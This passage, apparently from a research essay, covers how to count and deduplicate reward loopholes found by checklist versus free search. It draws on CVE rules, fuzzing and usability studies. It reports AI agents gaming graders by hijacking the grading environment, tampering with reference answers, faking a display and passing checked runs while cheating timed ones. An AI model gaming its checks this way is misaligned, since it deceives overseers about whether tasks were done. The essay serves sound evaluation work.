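|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 10 |
| Exploits | 15 | 9 |
| Root causes | 4 | 9 |
| Affected tasks | 10 | 6 |
| Classes | 2 | 6 |

Free search leads on reports and exploits, and the checklist leads on the coarser units, root causes and classes. A task is also a coarse unit, but free search leads on affected tasks because one of the defects it found affects every task. Counting affected tasks measures how far defects spread, which has little to do with how many there are.

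Real methods probably differ in this way. Someone using a checklist keeps moving on to the next question, while people and AI agents who search freely tend to keep using whatever has just worked. If so, the organisers' choice of unit partly determines which method wins. They favour the checklist further if they count classes and take those classes from its headings.

### One fix, one loophole

Root causes seem the natural unit for anyone who wants to repair a reward function, and the obvious rule is to count one loophole per fix. People in computer security have worked with a similar rule for years. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability an identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The organisations that assign the identifiers have to decide how many vulnerabilities a report contains.

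The people who assign CVE identifiers once counted vulnerabilities mainly by type, so two of the same type in the same version of a product got one identifier. To avoid inflated counts, they also treated everything that one person disclosed within 48 hours as a single disclosure. HSSEDI, an institute that worked for the US Department of Homeland Security, argued against counting by type in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), because security experts had never agreed whether a type is a matter of cause, impact or method of attack, and working out the type took a lot of research. HSSEDI proposed asking whether each vulnerability could be fixed independently of the others, and expected this to cut processing time by about 10 percent. Its objection to types applies equally well to the 11 labels in Terminal Wrench.

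The CVE Program adopted the proposal. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) say that independently fixable vulnerabilities should get different identifiers, and that two issues should share one if it is unclear whether they are independently fixable. An earlier version, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, makes clear that the test is whether a developer could fix one bug alone, whatever the developer actually does. Likewise, in a loophole trial, if a developer closes ten separately fixable loopholes by rewriting the whole grader, the method that found them should still get credit for ten. Fuzzing researchers use a related test, in which crashes come from the same bug if one patch stops them.

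For reward loopholes, "one fix, one loophole" can mean two tests. Under a merging test, two exploits count as one loophole if some fix blocks both. Under a splitting test, which is closer to the CVE rule, they count as two if some fix blocks one and leaves the other open. Most pairs of exploits meet both conditions, so the tests count them differently. Deleting the task blocks every exploit, so the merging test could reduce any list to a single loophole. Under the splitting test, every small variation could count as a separate loophole, because a ban on one exact sequence of actions blocks almost nothing else.

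The organisers therefore have to say which fixes they will consider, and one sensible condition is that legitimate solutions still earn their reward. Zhong and colleagues had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing the KernelBench grader. After the final round, the grader blocked every attack in their test set, but it also rejected every legitimate solution. If that counted as a fix, all the attacks would count as one loophole under the merging test. When Zhong and colleagues relaxed two of the defences, the grader accepted 98% of one model's legitimate solutions and 92% of another's, and still blocked every attack.

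Scorers can't fully check this condition by running a few known solutions. Zeng and colleagues describe a repaired grader for an image-classification task. It accepted all 11 recorded solutions but failed a new one, because the grader no longer received a file that the new solution needed.

The other condition is that a fix should correct what the grader measures, or protect the measurement, instead of recognising one particular exploit. This excludes bans on exact sequences of actions. Zeng and colleagues similarly told their repairing model to check behaviour instead of matching text, and to cover the whole class of attack.

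With both conditions in place, scorers can calculate the lowest defensible number of root causes. Let *B*(*f*) be the set of exploits that an allowed fix *f* blocks. The number is the size of the smallest group of allowed fixes whose sets *B*(*f*) together include every exploit. This method works even when comparing exploits in pairs gives no consistent grouping. Suppose that one fix blocks exploits A and B, another blocks B and C, and none blocks both A and C. Comparing pairs puts A with B and B with C but keeps A and C apart. The method gives a count of two, because those two fixes together block all three exploits and no single fix does.

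The splitting test gives an upper limit: the number of exploits, or groups of exploits, that an allowed fix could block without blocking the others. The count is fairly safe where the two limits agree, but they disagree in most of the hard cases.

### Broad fixes and narrow ones

Moving the grading program to a separate, isolated space is about as broad as a fix can be. When Zeng and colleagues did this on Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate with the guide to eight known exploits fell from 88.2% of attempts to 3.9%. Zhong and colleagues describe all eight exploits as ways of hijacking the environment or the software that the grader depends on, so counting them as one root cause seems right. The tasks clearly had other root causes too, because Sol still succeeded in 89.9% of attempts after the move when it could read the grader's code.

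The same fix can also close a gap unrelated to hijacking. Suppose an answer key was in the agent's folder and the move happened to remove it. The lower limit would then count the hijacking and the leaked answers as one loophole. The splitting test would count two, since someone could have deleted the answer key and changed nothing else. The splitting test gives the better answer here, because a developer who learned only about the hijacking might have protected the grader in some other way and left the answer key in the folder.

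The boat race shows the opposite difficulty, in which one reasonable fix stops more exploits than another. Rewarding each target only once would stop the circling but not a boat that drove the course backwards and hit each target once, while rewarding progress would stop both. Whether the two exploits count as one loophole or two therefore depends on which fix the designer has in mind.

In task 1219 of SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, the agent has to set up a virtual display so that a server can take screenshots of web pages at three resolutions. Zhong and colleagues show three independent ways to pass without a working display: fake software packages, a fake process, and a fake program that reports the right resolutions. They note that closing one leaves the others open, so there are three loopholes under the splitting test. But a grader that took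 a screenshot at each resolution and inspected it would probably reject all three. On that view, the task has one defect, because the grader checks for signs of a working display instead of testing the display.

Zhong and colleagues describe the three exploits differently in another part of the same paper, as a fake program, overwritten test files and hard-coded output. Only the fake program clearly appears in both lists. A scorer who received the lists as separate reports could count up to five exploits.

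A repair that is too narrow can raise the count during the search. Zeng and colleagues followed one KernelBench task through five rounds of attack and repair. The attacker first tampered with the saved correct answers, then copied them, then altered the reference program. Once repairs had blocked these attacks, it gave correct results when the grader was checking and results that took little computation when the grader was timing. After the next repair, it calculated one correct result and reused it. Counting accepted repairs would suggest five loopholes, but Zeng and colleagues describe two themes: interference with the reference answers and code, and the difference between checked runs and timed ones.

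Under the CVE rules, a flaw that remains after an incomplete fix may get a new identifier or keep the old one. A trial needs a stricter rule, because a method that keeps attacking a repaired grader will seem to find more loopholes when the repairs are narrower. Scorers can avoid this by waiting until the search is over and then grouping all the exploits by the fixes the original grader needed.

### Flaws that are harmless alone

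Some loopholes need two flaws. Suppose a grader reads the final score from a file, which is safe as long as the agent can't change it. Suppose also that the agent can write to a folder, which is safe as long as nothing important is in it. If the score file is in that folder, the agent can award itself full marks.

MITRE's rules allow for such combinations. If a bug doesn't qualify as a vulnerability by itself, the person assigning identifiers should consider whether it does when combined with others. MITRE's example combines a permissions problem, a predictable file name and a race condition (a flaw that depends on the timing of two processes). The current rules similarly treat two conditions as one vulnerability if one occurs only when the other does.

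By the same reasoning, the score file and the writable folder are one loophole, although a developer could close it in two ways. Counting flaws instead of working combinations would favour a checklist that has separate lines for file permissions and the grader's inputs, because its users would submit two entries, each accurate but describing only half of the loophole.

The count changes if one flaw is part of two combinations. If the folder also contains the tests, the agent can either change its score or weaken the tests. Making the folder read-only blocks both exploits, so the lower limit is one. Protecting only the score file or only the tests leaves the other exposed, so the upper limit is two.

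Scorers also need a default for cases they can't resolve, and the CVE rules have two. An authority should assign one identifier if it doesn't know whether two issues are independently fixable, but separate identifiers if it doesn't know whether two products are vulnerable because they share the same code. In a trial, merging doubtful cases protects better against inflated counts, but it lowers the count more for whichever method produces vaguer reports, which will often be free search. Publishing the number of doubtful cases for each method lets readers see how much the default matters.

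Even with these rules, the CVE Program lists the meaning of "independently fixable" as a matter of judgement. It can tolerate some inconsistency because an identifier only has to help people talk about the same vulnerability, and because the authorities can merge or split identifiers later. Inconsistency matters more in a trial, where two or three doubtful splits can account for the whole difference between the methods.

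### Three task counts for the same attacks

Three papers give different counts of affected tasks for the attacks in Terminal Wrench, even though counting tasks looks much simpler, since a task either has a valid exploit or doesn't. Bercovich and colleagues published theirs in April 2026, Zhong and colleagues in June and Zeng and colleagues in October. Six people contributed to all three papers, and each paper gives a total of 3,632 successful attacks by the same three models.

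| Paper | Hackable tasks | From SETA | From the other benchmarks | From Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

Published rates differ partly because the benchmarks overlap. The five benchmarks contain 1,968 tasks, but 108 are repeats, which leaves 1,860. Bercovich and colleagues count 348 hackable tasks with the repeats and 331 without them. Zhong and colleagues report a rate of 16%, which divides 323 tasks, counted without repeats, by the full 1,968, including repeats. Dividing by 1,860 gives 17%.

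Overlap can't explain the jump to 409. Even with the repeats, Bercovich and colleagues found only 107 hackable tasks outside SETA, compared with 171 in the October paper. The new total is also higher than the 395 tasks that had at least one hack in the first, looser stage of the April search. And if all 3,632 attacks belong to 331 tasks, they can't show that 409 tasks are hackable. Either Zeng and colleagues used further evidence for at least 78 tasks, or they defined a task differently, or one of the figures is wrong. None of the papers explains the difference.

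The consequences are largest for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. A developer would think from the April paper that about 16% of its tasks were hackable, and from the October paper that 53% were. A published list of the affected tasks and the attacks for each would let readers trace such a change.

### Success per attempt and per task

Studies of automated attackers often report success rates instead of totals, and a rate also needs a defined unit. Zeng and colleagues made three attempts at each task and report both a per-trial rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, and a per-task rate, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

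After the move to isolated grading, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on Terminal Bench at 19.9% per attempt when they attacked without a guide. Each model had about 61 successes from three attempts at each of 102 tasks, but Sol succeeded on 32 tasks (31.4%) and Gemini on 29 (28.4%). Those 61 successes could have fallen on as few as 21 tasks or as many as 61, so the rate per attempt is a poor measure of how many tasks are vulnerable.

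If every attempt on every task had the same independent 19.9% chance of success, a model would succeed at least once on 1 − (1 − 0.199)³, or about 49%, of the tasks. Both models succeeded on far fewer, so their successes must have clustered on the easier tasks. Counting attempts gives those tasks extra weight.

The choice of unit also affects the comparison between guided and unguided search. On the original version of Terminal Bench, the guide to known exploits helped Gemini succeed on 47 tasks (46.1%), compared with 38 (37.3%) without it. But Gemini succeeded in the same share of attempts, 23.2%, with or without the guide.

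Counting per attempt or per task can change which attacker ranks first. When attackers could read the code of the repaired KernelBench grader, Claude Opus 5 did much better than Sol per attempt, 81.1% to 62.9%, but Sol was slightly ahead per task, 90.6% to 88.7%. Opus is the better choice for someone who plans to run an attacker once on each task. With three runs per task, there is no strong reason to prefer either, because the per-task gap is only one task out of 53.

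Counting in fine units can make a result look more certain than it is. Zhong and colleagues tested whether their repairs to 77 Terminal Bench tasks had made legitimate solutions fail more often. The acceptance rate fell by 10.9 percentage points when they counted attempts and by 10.4 when they counted tasks, but the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the repairs had no effect) was 0.011 for attempts and 0.112 for tasks. Only the drop per attempt is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. There were about three times as many attempts as tasks, but attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. Treating every exploit in a loophole trial as independent would be the same mistake, since exploits with a common root cause tend to turn up together.

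### Fixing the unit in advance

The purpose of the trial should determine the main unit of counting, and the organisers should publish their choice before anyone submits a report. Counting root causes suits a team that wants to repair a reward function. Counting affected tasks suits a team deciding which of its thousands of environments to withdraw from training. Counting exploits is better for people who want examples for testing a monitor, because the monitor has to recognise many variations of the same trick. Counting classes helps show whether a method has a blind spot, provided that the taxonomy comes from someone who did not design either method.

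The published rule should also include the conditions on fixes, the default for doubtful cases and how repeated tasks are treated. If the rule turns out to be bad, the organisers can change it, but only for the next trial. The CVE Program likewise forbids applying new counting rules to existing identifiers.

Scorers should record every level, even if they intend to report only one. They should link each report to the exploit it describes, the narrowest and widest allowed fixes that would block the exploit, the tasks on which it works and its class. They should pool the exploits from all the methods before listing fixes, because if they worked on each method separately, they might think of wide fixes for one and narrow fixes for another. The extra work is modest, since scorers have to read each report closely anyway, and it lets others recount the results with a different unit.

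The organisers should report at least two levels for each method, one fine and one coarse, and say which was the main unit. Exploits and root causes are a good pair for a single reward function. If the number of root causes is in doubt, the organisers should give its lower and upper limits. If the trial covers many tasks, they should also report the number of affected tasks. In the invented example above, they would report 15 exploits and 4 root causes for free search, and 9 of each for the checklist. Based on those figures, a team repairing its graders would choose the checklist, but it would also want to know that free search had found the one defect that affected all ten tasks.

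## Merging reports that describe the same loophole

Once the organisers have chosen a unit to count, the scorers have to decide which reports describe the same item. Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues (2011), in *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, call matching and merging a major source of confounds when researchers compare usability methods. A difference in how scorers merged two lists of reports can look like a difference between the methods that produced them. The examples below count root causes, but the same steps work for exploits.

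### A procedure for merging

Reports vary a lot in length and wording, so the scorers start by rewriting each one in a common form. Four fields are enough: the term of the reward that pays, the behaviour, why the behaviour pays, and a fix that would stop it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for dirt that passes a sensor in its intake, plus a bonus for finishing quickly. Three reports might look like this:

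| Entry | Reward term | Behaviour | Why it pays | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dirt collected | Empties its bag and vacuums up the same dirt | The sensor counts dirt every time it enters | Subtract dirt that leaves the bag |
| B | Dirt collected and time bonus | Empties its bag by the charger, vacuums that up and stops early | The sensor counts the dirt again, and nothing checks the other rooms | Not stated |
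| C | Time bonus | Stops early and leaves the far rooms dirty | The bonus depends only on when the run ends | Pay the bonus only if the floor is clean |

Whoever rewrites a report should keep the original text and leave blank any field the report doesn't cover, as with the fix for B. Otherwise they may turn a vague remark into a precise finding that its author never made.

The idea of a common form comes from usability research. Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson (1997) argued in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* that existing ways of matching predicted problems to users' actual problems lacked rigour or generality, and they designed a structured report to improve the matches. But a form can also change what people report. Woolrych and colleagues cite research in which a more demanding form raised the validity of evaluators' reports but not their thoroughness.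 If only the checklist group fills in the form, the trial measures the combined effect of the checklist and the form. The organisers can avoid this by giving both groups the same form or by having the scorers fill it in afterwards.

Next, the scorers put the entries from all the methods into one pool, shuffle them and remove the method labels. At least two scorers then sort the pool into groups independently. If the exploits can run, the scorers should test doubtful pairs by applying the fix for one entry and rerunning the other's exploit, then repeating the test with the entries swapped. If the exploits can't run, the scorers judge from the completed forms. When they group by root cause, the fix and the reason the exploit earned reward are better guides than the behaviour, because one defect can allow many behaviours.

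The scorers then compare their groupings and discuss only the entries they placed differently. If they still disagree, a third scorer decides or they apply the default the organisers published for doubtful cases. They also keep their original groupings so that readers can see how much the discussion changed.

The people merging the reports log every merge they make and every proposed merge they reject. For each one, they record the entries involved, the reason, and whether they decided by a test or by judgement. A reader who disagrees with a decision can then reverse it and recount. Each method gets one finding for every merged group that contains at least one of its entries, however many it contributed.

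### One pool instead of two lists

In usability work, analysts usually remove the duplicates within each list of problems and then combine the lists. *Argumentation Models for Usability Problem Analysis in Individual and Collaborative Settings* (Hvannberg, Law and Halldórsdóttir, 2018) calls these steps filtering and merging. This routine is a reasonable way to produce a single master list, but it can bias a comparison of methods because people may filter the lists by different standards.

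Pooling the entries from all methods before merging them lets scorers apply one standard throughout. Suppose each list is merged separately, and free search submits 30 entries, many of them about the same trick, while the checklist submits 12 that cover different parts of the reward. Someone filtering the 30 will soon get used to merging anything similar, but may treat every entry in the shorter list as new because nothing in it looks repetitive. A pair of entries from free search could then count as one loophole, while an equally similar pair from the checklist counts as two.

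An entry from one method can also help scorers decide whether to merge two entries from the other. The checklist may produce one entry about dirt that falls out of the robot's bag and another about dirt that the robot tips out on purpose. If free search finds that subtracting any dirt that leaves the bag would stop both, the scorers have a good reason to merge the two entries. They would not have that information if they filtered the checklist's entries alone.

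Pooling also shows how far the methods overlap. If scorers miss a match between the lists, each method appears to find more loopholes that the other missed, although neither method's total changes. Suppose the checklist found 10 loopholes and free search found 8, with 5 in common, for a pool of 13. If the scorers miss two of the five matches, the pool appears to hold 15, and the number that only free search found rises from 3 to 5. An organisation that already uses the checklist would then overestimate how many more loopholes it would find by adding free search.

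### When matches form a chain

Scorers usually compare entries in pairs, and matches can form chains. In the table above, a scorer might match A with B because the robot collects the same dirt twice in both, and match B with C because the robot stops before the floor is clean in both. If the scorer then groups all matched entries together, A and C count as one loophole, even though someone could fix either without fixing the other.

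In this case the scorers should have split B while rewriting it, since it describes two exploits. One half would match A and the other C, leaving two groups and no chain. Splitting compound reports early probably prevents many chains, but some entries still fall between two groups. A safer rule for these is to let an entry join a group only if a single allowed fix would block both the entry and everything already in the group.

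This rule still doesn't determine where to put an entry that fits two groups, and the choice can affect the score. Suppose the checklist yields entries A and M, free search yields entry C, and M would fit with either A or C. If M goes with A, each method has one finding. If M goes with C, the checklist has two and free search still has one. The scorers should place such entries before they see the method labels again, and mark them in the log as doubtful.

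Chains become more likely as the pool grows, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of entries. The 42 entries from the two lists above form 42 × 41 ÷ 2 = 861 pairs. If the scorers wrongly matched 1% of them, they would create about nine false links, and each could join two whole groups.

### How false splits favour the longer list

Suppose a method submits *m* valid reports of *n* different loopholes. One report of each loophole should count, which gives *n*. The remaining *m* − *n* reports are surplus. If the scorers wrongly keep each surplus report as a new loophole with probability *q*, they add *q*(*m* − *n*) false findings on average, so:

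Expected count = *n* + *q*(*m* − *n*)

*q* ranges from 0, when merging is perfect and the count is right, to 1, when nothing is merged and the count is the number of reports. Between these extremes, the error depends on how often a method reports the same loophole.

Suppose the checklist produces 12 reports that describe 10 loopholes, and free search produces 30 reports that describe 8. The checklist then has 2 surplus reports and free search has 22, so their expected counts are 10 + 2*q* and 8 + 22*q*.

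| Share of surplus reports kept as new (*q*) | Checklist | Free search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 1 | 12 | 30 |

In general, the methods tie when *q* equals the difference in true loopholes divided by the difference in surplus reports, which here is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. Above that, free search appears to win, so scorers who recognise 85% of repeats would pick the wrong winner on average.

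A single trial can give the wrong result even below that point. If *q* is 0.05 and the errors are independent, free search would come out ahead about 9% of the time and tie about 19% of the time.

The two methods may also have different values of *q*. Repeats are easier to spot when an AI agent resubmits an exploit in almost the same words than when thirty people describe one exploit in their own words. If the scorers missed 5% of free search's repeats and 30% of the checklist's, the expected counts would be 9.1 for free search and 10.6 for the checklist, so the checklist would still be ahead.

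False merges lower the count. If each loophole after a method's first has a probability *r* of being wrongly merged into another of that method's loopholes, and there are no false splits, the expected count is *n* − *r*(*n* − 1). With *r* at 0.2, the checklist's expected count would fall from 10 to 8.2 and free search's from 8 to 6.6. The lead shrinks from 2 to 1.6, but false merges can't reverse it while *r* is the same for both methods.

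Wrong merges can reverse the ranking of two methods if they are more common for one method than for the other. At a rate of 0.3 for the checklist and 0.05 for free search, the expected counts are 7.3 and 7.65, which puts free search ahead. The rates could differ this way if the checklist encourages stock phrases that make different loopholes sound alike. Scorers therefore need to estimate the rates of wrong merges and missed merges separately for each method, which they can do by rechecking a random sample of merges and a random sample of entries they kept apart.

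### What fuzzing researchers found

In fuzzing, one bug can cause thousands of crashes, so mistakenly counting it as several bugs can decide a comparison. Most of the 32 papers surveyed in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) removed duplicate crashing inputs by some rule of thumb and counted the rest. Only about a quarter directly measured the number of bugs.

Two rules for counting unique crashes were especially common. The first, used by the popular fuzzer AFL, counts a crash as unique if it includes a transition between two pieces of code that no earlier crash included, or lacks one that all earlier crashes included. The second, stack hashing, counts crashes as one if the last few functions active when the program crashed were the same.

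To test these rules, Klees and colleagues ran AFL and a newer version, AFLFast, on cxxfilt, a program that decodes function names in compiled software. Each run lasted 24 hours because a different fuzzer can do better in shorter runs. The runs produced 57,142 crashing inputs that counted as unique under AFL's rule.

Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so Klees and colleagues could use the fixes to work out which crashes came from the same bug. They built all 812 later versions of the program and ran every crashing input on each one. When an input stopped crashing at one version, they attributed the crash to the bug that version fixed. A crash can disappear by chance, so they added tools that detect memory errors even when the program keeps running. They then read every change that had stopped a crash to check that it fixed only one bug, and split one large change into five.

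Apart from a small number of inputs that still crashed the latest version or had no clear explanation, everything came down to nine bugs.

| Unit | Count | Count per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that AFL's rule calls unique | 57,044 | about 6,300 |
| Stack hashes | 595 | about 66 |
| Bugs | 9 | 1 |

Counting crashes instead of bugs also made AFLFast's advantage over AFL look much larger. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.066).

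The formula shows why stack hashing overcounted so badly even though it removed nearly all the duplicates. If the 57,044 inputs are the reports and the nine bugs are the loopholes, *q* was only about 586 ÷ 57,035, or 1%, but 1% of the surplus reports was still 65 times the true count. AI agents can also produce many reports per loophole in a trial. If the 3,632 successful attacks in Terminal Wrench came from, say, 40 root causes, a 1% rate of false splits would raise the count to about 76.

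Stack hashing also produced false merges. About 16% of the hashes belonged to crashes from more than one bug, and these errors were worst for some of the rarest bugs. One bug caused only two crashes, and both had hashes shared with other bugs, so anyone who kept one crash per hash could have lost it entirely. The most common bug had 31,103 crashes and 362 hashes, only 19 of them shared, so it would have survived the false merges but been counted hundreds of times. Scorers in a loophole trial could likewise overcount an obvious loophole and lose an unusual one that only one person noticed.

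Adjusting the rule to avoid splitting one bug into several makes it more likely to merge different bugs, and vice versa. Klees and colleagues give an example in which a faulty function corrupts some text and the program crashes two functions later. Comparing the last three functions correctly treats all such crashes as one bug. Comparing five splits them according to what called the faulty function, and comparing two merges them with crashes from any other function that corrupts text in the same way. Scorers face the same tradeoff when they decide how much detail in a report to ignore.

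These figures come from one program. Klees and colleagues also acknowledge they may have miscounted a few bugs, because their tools don't catch every memory error and other people might divide the fixes differently. Neither problem could explain the gap between nine and 57,000.

### Better automatic merging

Later researchers improved on these rules by removing irrelevant detail before comparing crashes. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) repeatedly alters each crashing input so that the program runs as little code as possible but still crashes. It then draws a graph of the code that still runs and groups inputs with similar graphs. This makes crashes easier to match because most of the variation between them has nothing to do with the bug.

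Jiang and colleagues tested the crash-grouping tool Igor on ten programs with 39 known bugs, using 5,531 crashing inputs from a collection of about 254,000. Igor sorted the inputs into 48 groups, while other methods gave counts at least ten times too high. In one program, xmllint, 8 bugs produced 901 different call stacks, which Igor reduced to 14 groups.

The total of 48 makes the grouping look slightly better than it was. Igor produced ten groups too many across three of the programs, but in a fourth it found two groups where there were three bugs. These errors partly cancel out, so a total close to the true number of bugs doesn't prove that the groups are right. Giving Igor more time to trim the inputs didn't always help. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the time from 15 to 30 minutes per input, the number of groups for xmllint rose from 14 to 18.

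Scorers can trim loophole reports in the same way. If a transcript shows an AI agent taking twelve steps before it gets an unearned reward, a scorer can remove the steps one at a time and keep only those the exploit needs. Two exploits that looked different may then turn out to be the same, and the shortened version is easier to describe in the common form.

Even a careful system whose output developers read leaves many duplicates. *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied Syzbot, which continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. Syzbot merges crashes of the same type in the same function, and it had grouped 3.24 million crashes into 2,526 bug reports. Mu and colleagues linked reports that the same patch had closed, checked them by hand, and found 1,686 distinct bugs. At least one duplicate existed for 47.1% of the reports.

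Syzbot therefore overcounted by about 50%, although it wrongly started a new report for only about one surplus crash in 3,900. This overcount is much smaller than the one in cxxfilt, but it could easily reverse a comparison between two methods if one produced more repeat findings than the other.

Five Linux experts then examined 120 of the duplicated bugs to find out why Syzbot had missed the matches. They identified six causes: differences in inputs, the timing of parallel processes, memory layout, kernel versions, error-detection tools, and how compilers fold one function into another. Most of these come from the test conditions rather than the bug. Two reports of the same reward loophole could similarly look different because the searchers used different models or versions of the environment. Scorers should rerun both exploits under the same conditions before deciding that the loopholes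 are different.

Mu and colleagues used this approach to detect duplicates automatically. Among other things, they swapped the programs that triggered the crashes, so that each ran under the other report's conditions. Their methods identified 80% of duplicate pairs and wrongly matched only 0.01% of non-duplicate pairs. The 2,526 reports form about 3.2 million pairs, so even that rate would produce roughly 320 false matches if it held across all of them.

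False merges do less harm in syzbot than in a trial. If syzbot combines two bugs in one report and a developer fixes only one, its continuing tests will soon produce the crash again. A trial ends when the search does, so a loophole that the scorers merged by mistake will not be found again. However, Mu and colleagues also found that missed duplicates led some developers to write incomplete patches, because they had seen only part of a bug's behaviour.

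### How far people agree about matches

Researchers can merge crash reports reliably because they can run a patch and see which crashes it stops. They can't test a fix to a driving reward this way until someone has trained a car on it, so scorers have to rely on judgement, as they do in usability research.

*The evaluator effect*, a review of usability studies, found that average agreement between two people evaluating the same system with the same method ranged from 5% to 65%. These figures depend partly on who decided which reports described the same problem. Suppose two evaluators list ten problems each, and agreement is the number of problems both found divided by the number of distinct problems found by either. If the person comparing the lists matches four problems, agreement is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. Someone who matches more loosely and pairs seven would get 7 ÷ 13, or 54%, from the same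 lists.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær studied this by having 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, first alone and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. The evaluators agreed on about 40% of problems. The figures were similar for individuals, teams and experts, but the three groups fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar.

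Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that researchers should not assume a correct matching exists. They argue that people match problems to make sense of them, and that different people can reasonably do this in different ways. This is a serious objection to the formula above, which treats *n* as a fact, because if no correct matching exists, there is no true number of loopholes.

The objection is strongest when nobody has defined the unit being counted. Once the organisers have said which fixes they allow, and if the exploits can be run, they can test whether one fix blocks two exploits. For a reward that nobody can test yet, *n* is only the number that a particular rule and group of scorers would give. The organisers can still have several people group the pooled reports independently, then count the findings under each grouping. If the checklist wins under every grouping, the result doesn't depend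 on knowing which one is correct. If the winner changes, the trial has not shown which method is better.

Even with a stated rule for matching, the result depends on which rule is chosen. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 52 novices match the same set of usability problems, taken from three studies in which users thought aloud. Each novice used one of four techniques: comparing the solutions to the problems, sorting the problems as if setting priorities for the application's owner, or following one of two published frameworks, one of them by Lavery and colleagues. The techniques produced different numbers of groups and put different problems together.

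Matching reports by fix works best for crashes, but Hvannberg and colleagues report that it produced the lowest agreement for usability problems. This is awkward for anyone who counts loopholes by fix. The likely reason is that a crash has an actual patch, while evaluators have to imagine the solution to a usability problem and imagine different ones. The boat race has two plausible fixes, so it could cause the same disagreement.

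Scorers could reduce this source of disagreement by agreeing on a list of fixes for the whole pool before matching entries. Each scorer would then mark which entries each listed fix blocks, instead of inventing fixes alone. No one seems to have tested this with reward loopholes, so any trial that does should publish how closely its scorers agreed.

Discussion may not improve the matches much. In Hornbæk and Frøkjær's study of the 50 novices, matching in teams appeared to raise agreement, and the evaluators were more satisfied with it. But in *Problems of Consolidating Usability Problems* (Law and Hvannberg, 2008), ten novices merged problems both alone and together, and they merged too readily when working together. The number of problems fell as a result, while the severity ratings rose too much. Law and Hvannberg attribute this to novices being easy to persuade when negotiating. In the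 formulas, discussion may lower *q* but raise *r*.

The evidence that people merge or discard more problems in pairs than alone is mixed. In *Novice evaluators' behavior when consolidating usability problems individually or collaboratively* (Hvannberg and Law, 2017), eight novices tended to keep problems when alone that they merged or discarded in pairs, and they were more confident in pairs. A larger study, *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined*, had 45 novices merge four lists either alone or in pairs and found no significant difference. Because discussion might produce false merges, scorers should at least record their own decisions before they talk.

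People also struggle to explain why they merged two problems. Hvannberg and colleagues interviewed eight novices, who could justify calling something a problem much better than they could justify a merge. The researchers suggest templates with fields for a claim, the reasons for it and possible exceptions. For a loophole trial, the log could have fields for the fix that blocks both entries and for any evidence that would show the merge to be wrong. If a scorer can't name a fix that blocks both, the merge is probably too doubtful to make.

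### Matching with language models

People can sort a few dozen entries, but 3,632 reports form about 6.6 million pairs, so large trials need some automatic help. One option is to have a model turn each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings. Software can quickly compare these lists and treat two reports as duplicates if their similarity is above a set level.

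However, similar wording doesn't always mean a shared root cause. Reports that an agent can edit its tests and that it can edit its score file would probably get similar embeddings, but they may need different fixes. The two descriptions of the boat race, one about missing rewards for progress and one about targets that give reward repeatedly, might get less similar embeddings even though they describe the same loophole. Embeddings are therefore better for suggesting pairs to check than for deciding which pairs match.

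David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, had a related problem when they tested whether three language models could find six known software bugs. They gave each model the file containing the bug and three attempts. Two of the six bugs were in the same file, and an automatic keyword-based grader could not reliably distinguish reports of the target bug from reports of something else in that file. David and Gervais used the grader only as a rough check and matched the reports by hand. A matching report had to identify the location, the root cause, how an attacker would trigger the bug and a plausible impact.

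The matching rule affected the score. GPT-5.5 found the target bug in 5 of 18 attempts, which covered two of the six bugs. It also found a third bug while looking for the other bug in the same file. That attempt fails if a report must match the assigned target, but succeeds if it can match any bug on the list. The number of reports was a poor predictor of the score under either rule. Kimi K2 submitted 21 candidate bugs, while the other two models submitted 16 each, but none of Kimi K2's candidates matched a target.

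A language model could do the matching by reading two entries and judging whether one fix would block both. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published figures on how often a model agrees with people about whether two loophole reports match. The closest figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who found 83% agreement between two people matching strategies to legal amendments. Accuracy figures for language-model judges usually cover a different task, such as deciding whether a single response is unsafe.

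Organisers who want to use a model should test it on pairs that people have already judged, and measure both the share of true matches it misses and the share of different pairs it wrongly matches. These two rates show whether the count will be too high or too low. Overall agreement is less useful because most pairs in a pool don't match. If 60 of the 861 pairs in the earlier example did, a model that called every pair different would agree with people 93% of the time but would never merge anything. The organisers should calculate both rates for each method's reports, in case the model handles one style of writing better.

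### Clustering once and comparing equal samples

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of searching for inputs that make a language model or an in-car assistant fail. To avoid comparing raw totals, they pooled the failures from all the searches and computed an embedding of each input and response. Software then grouped the failures, starting with each in its own cluster and repeatedly joining the closest clusters.

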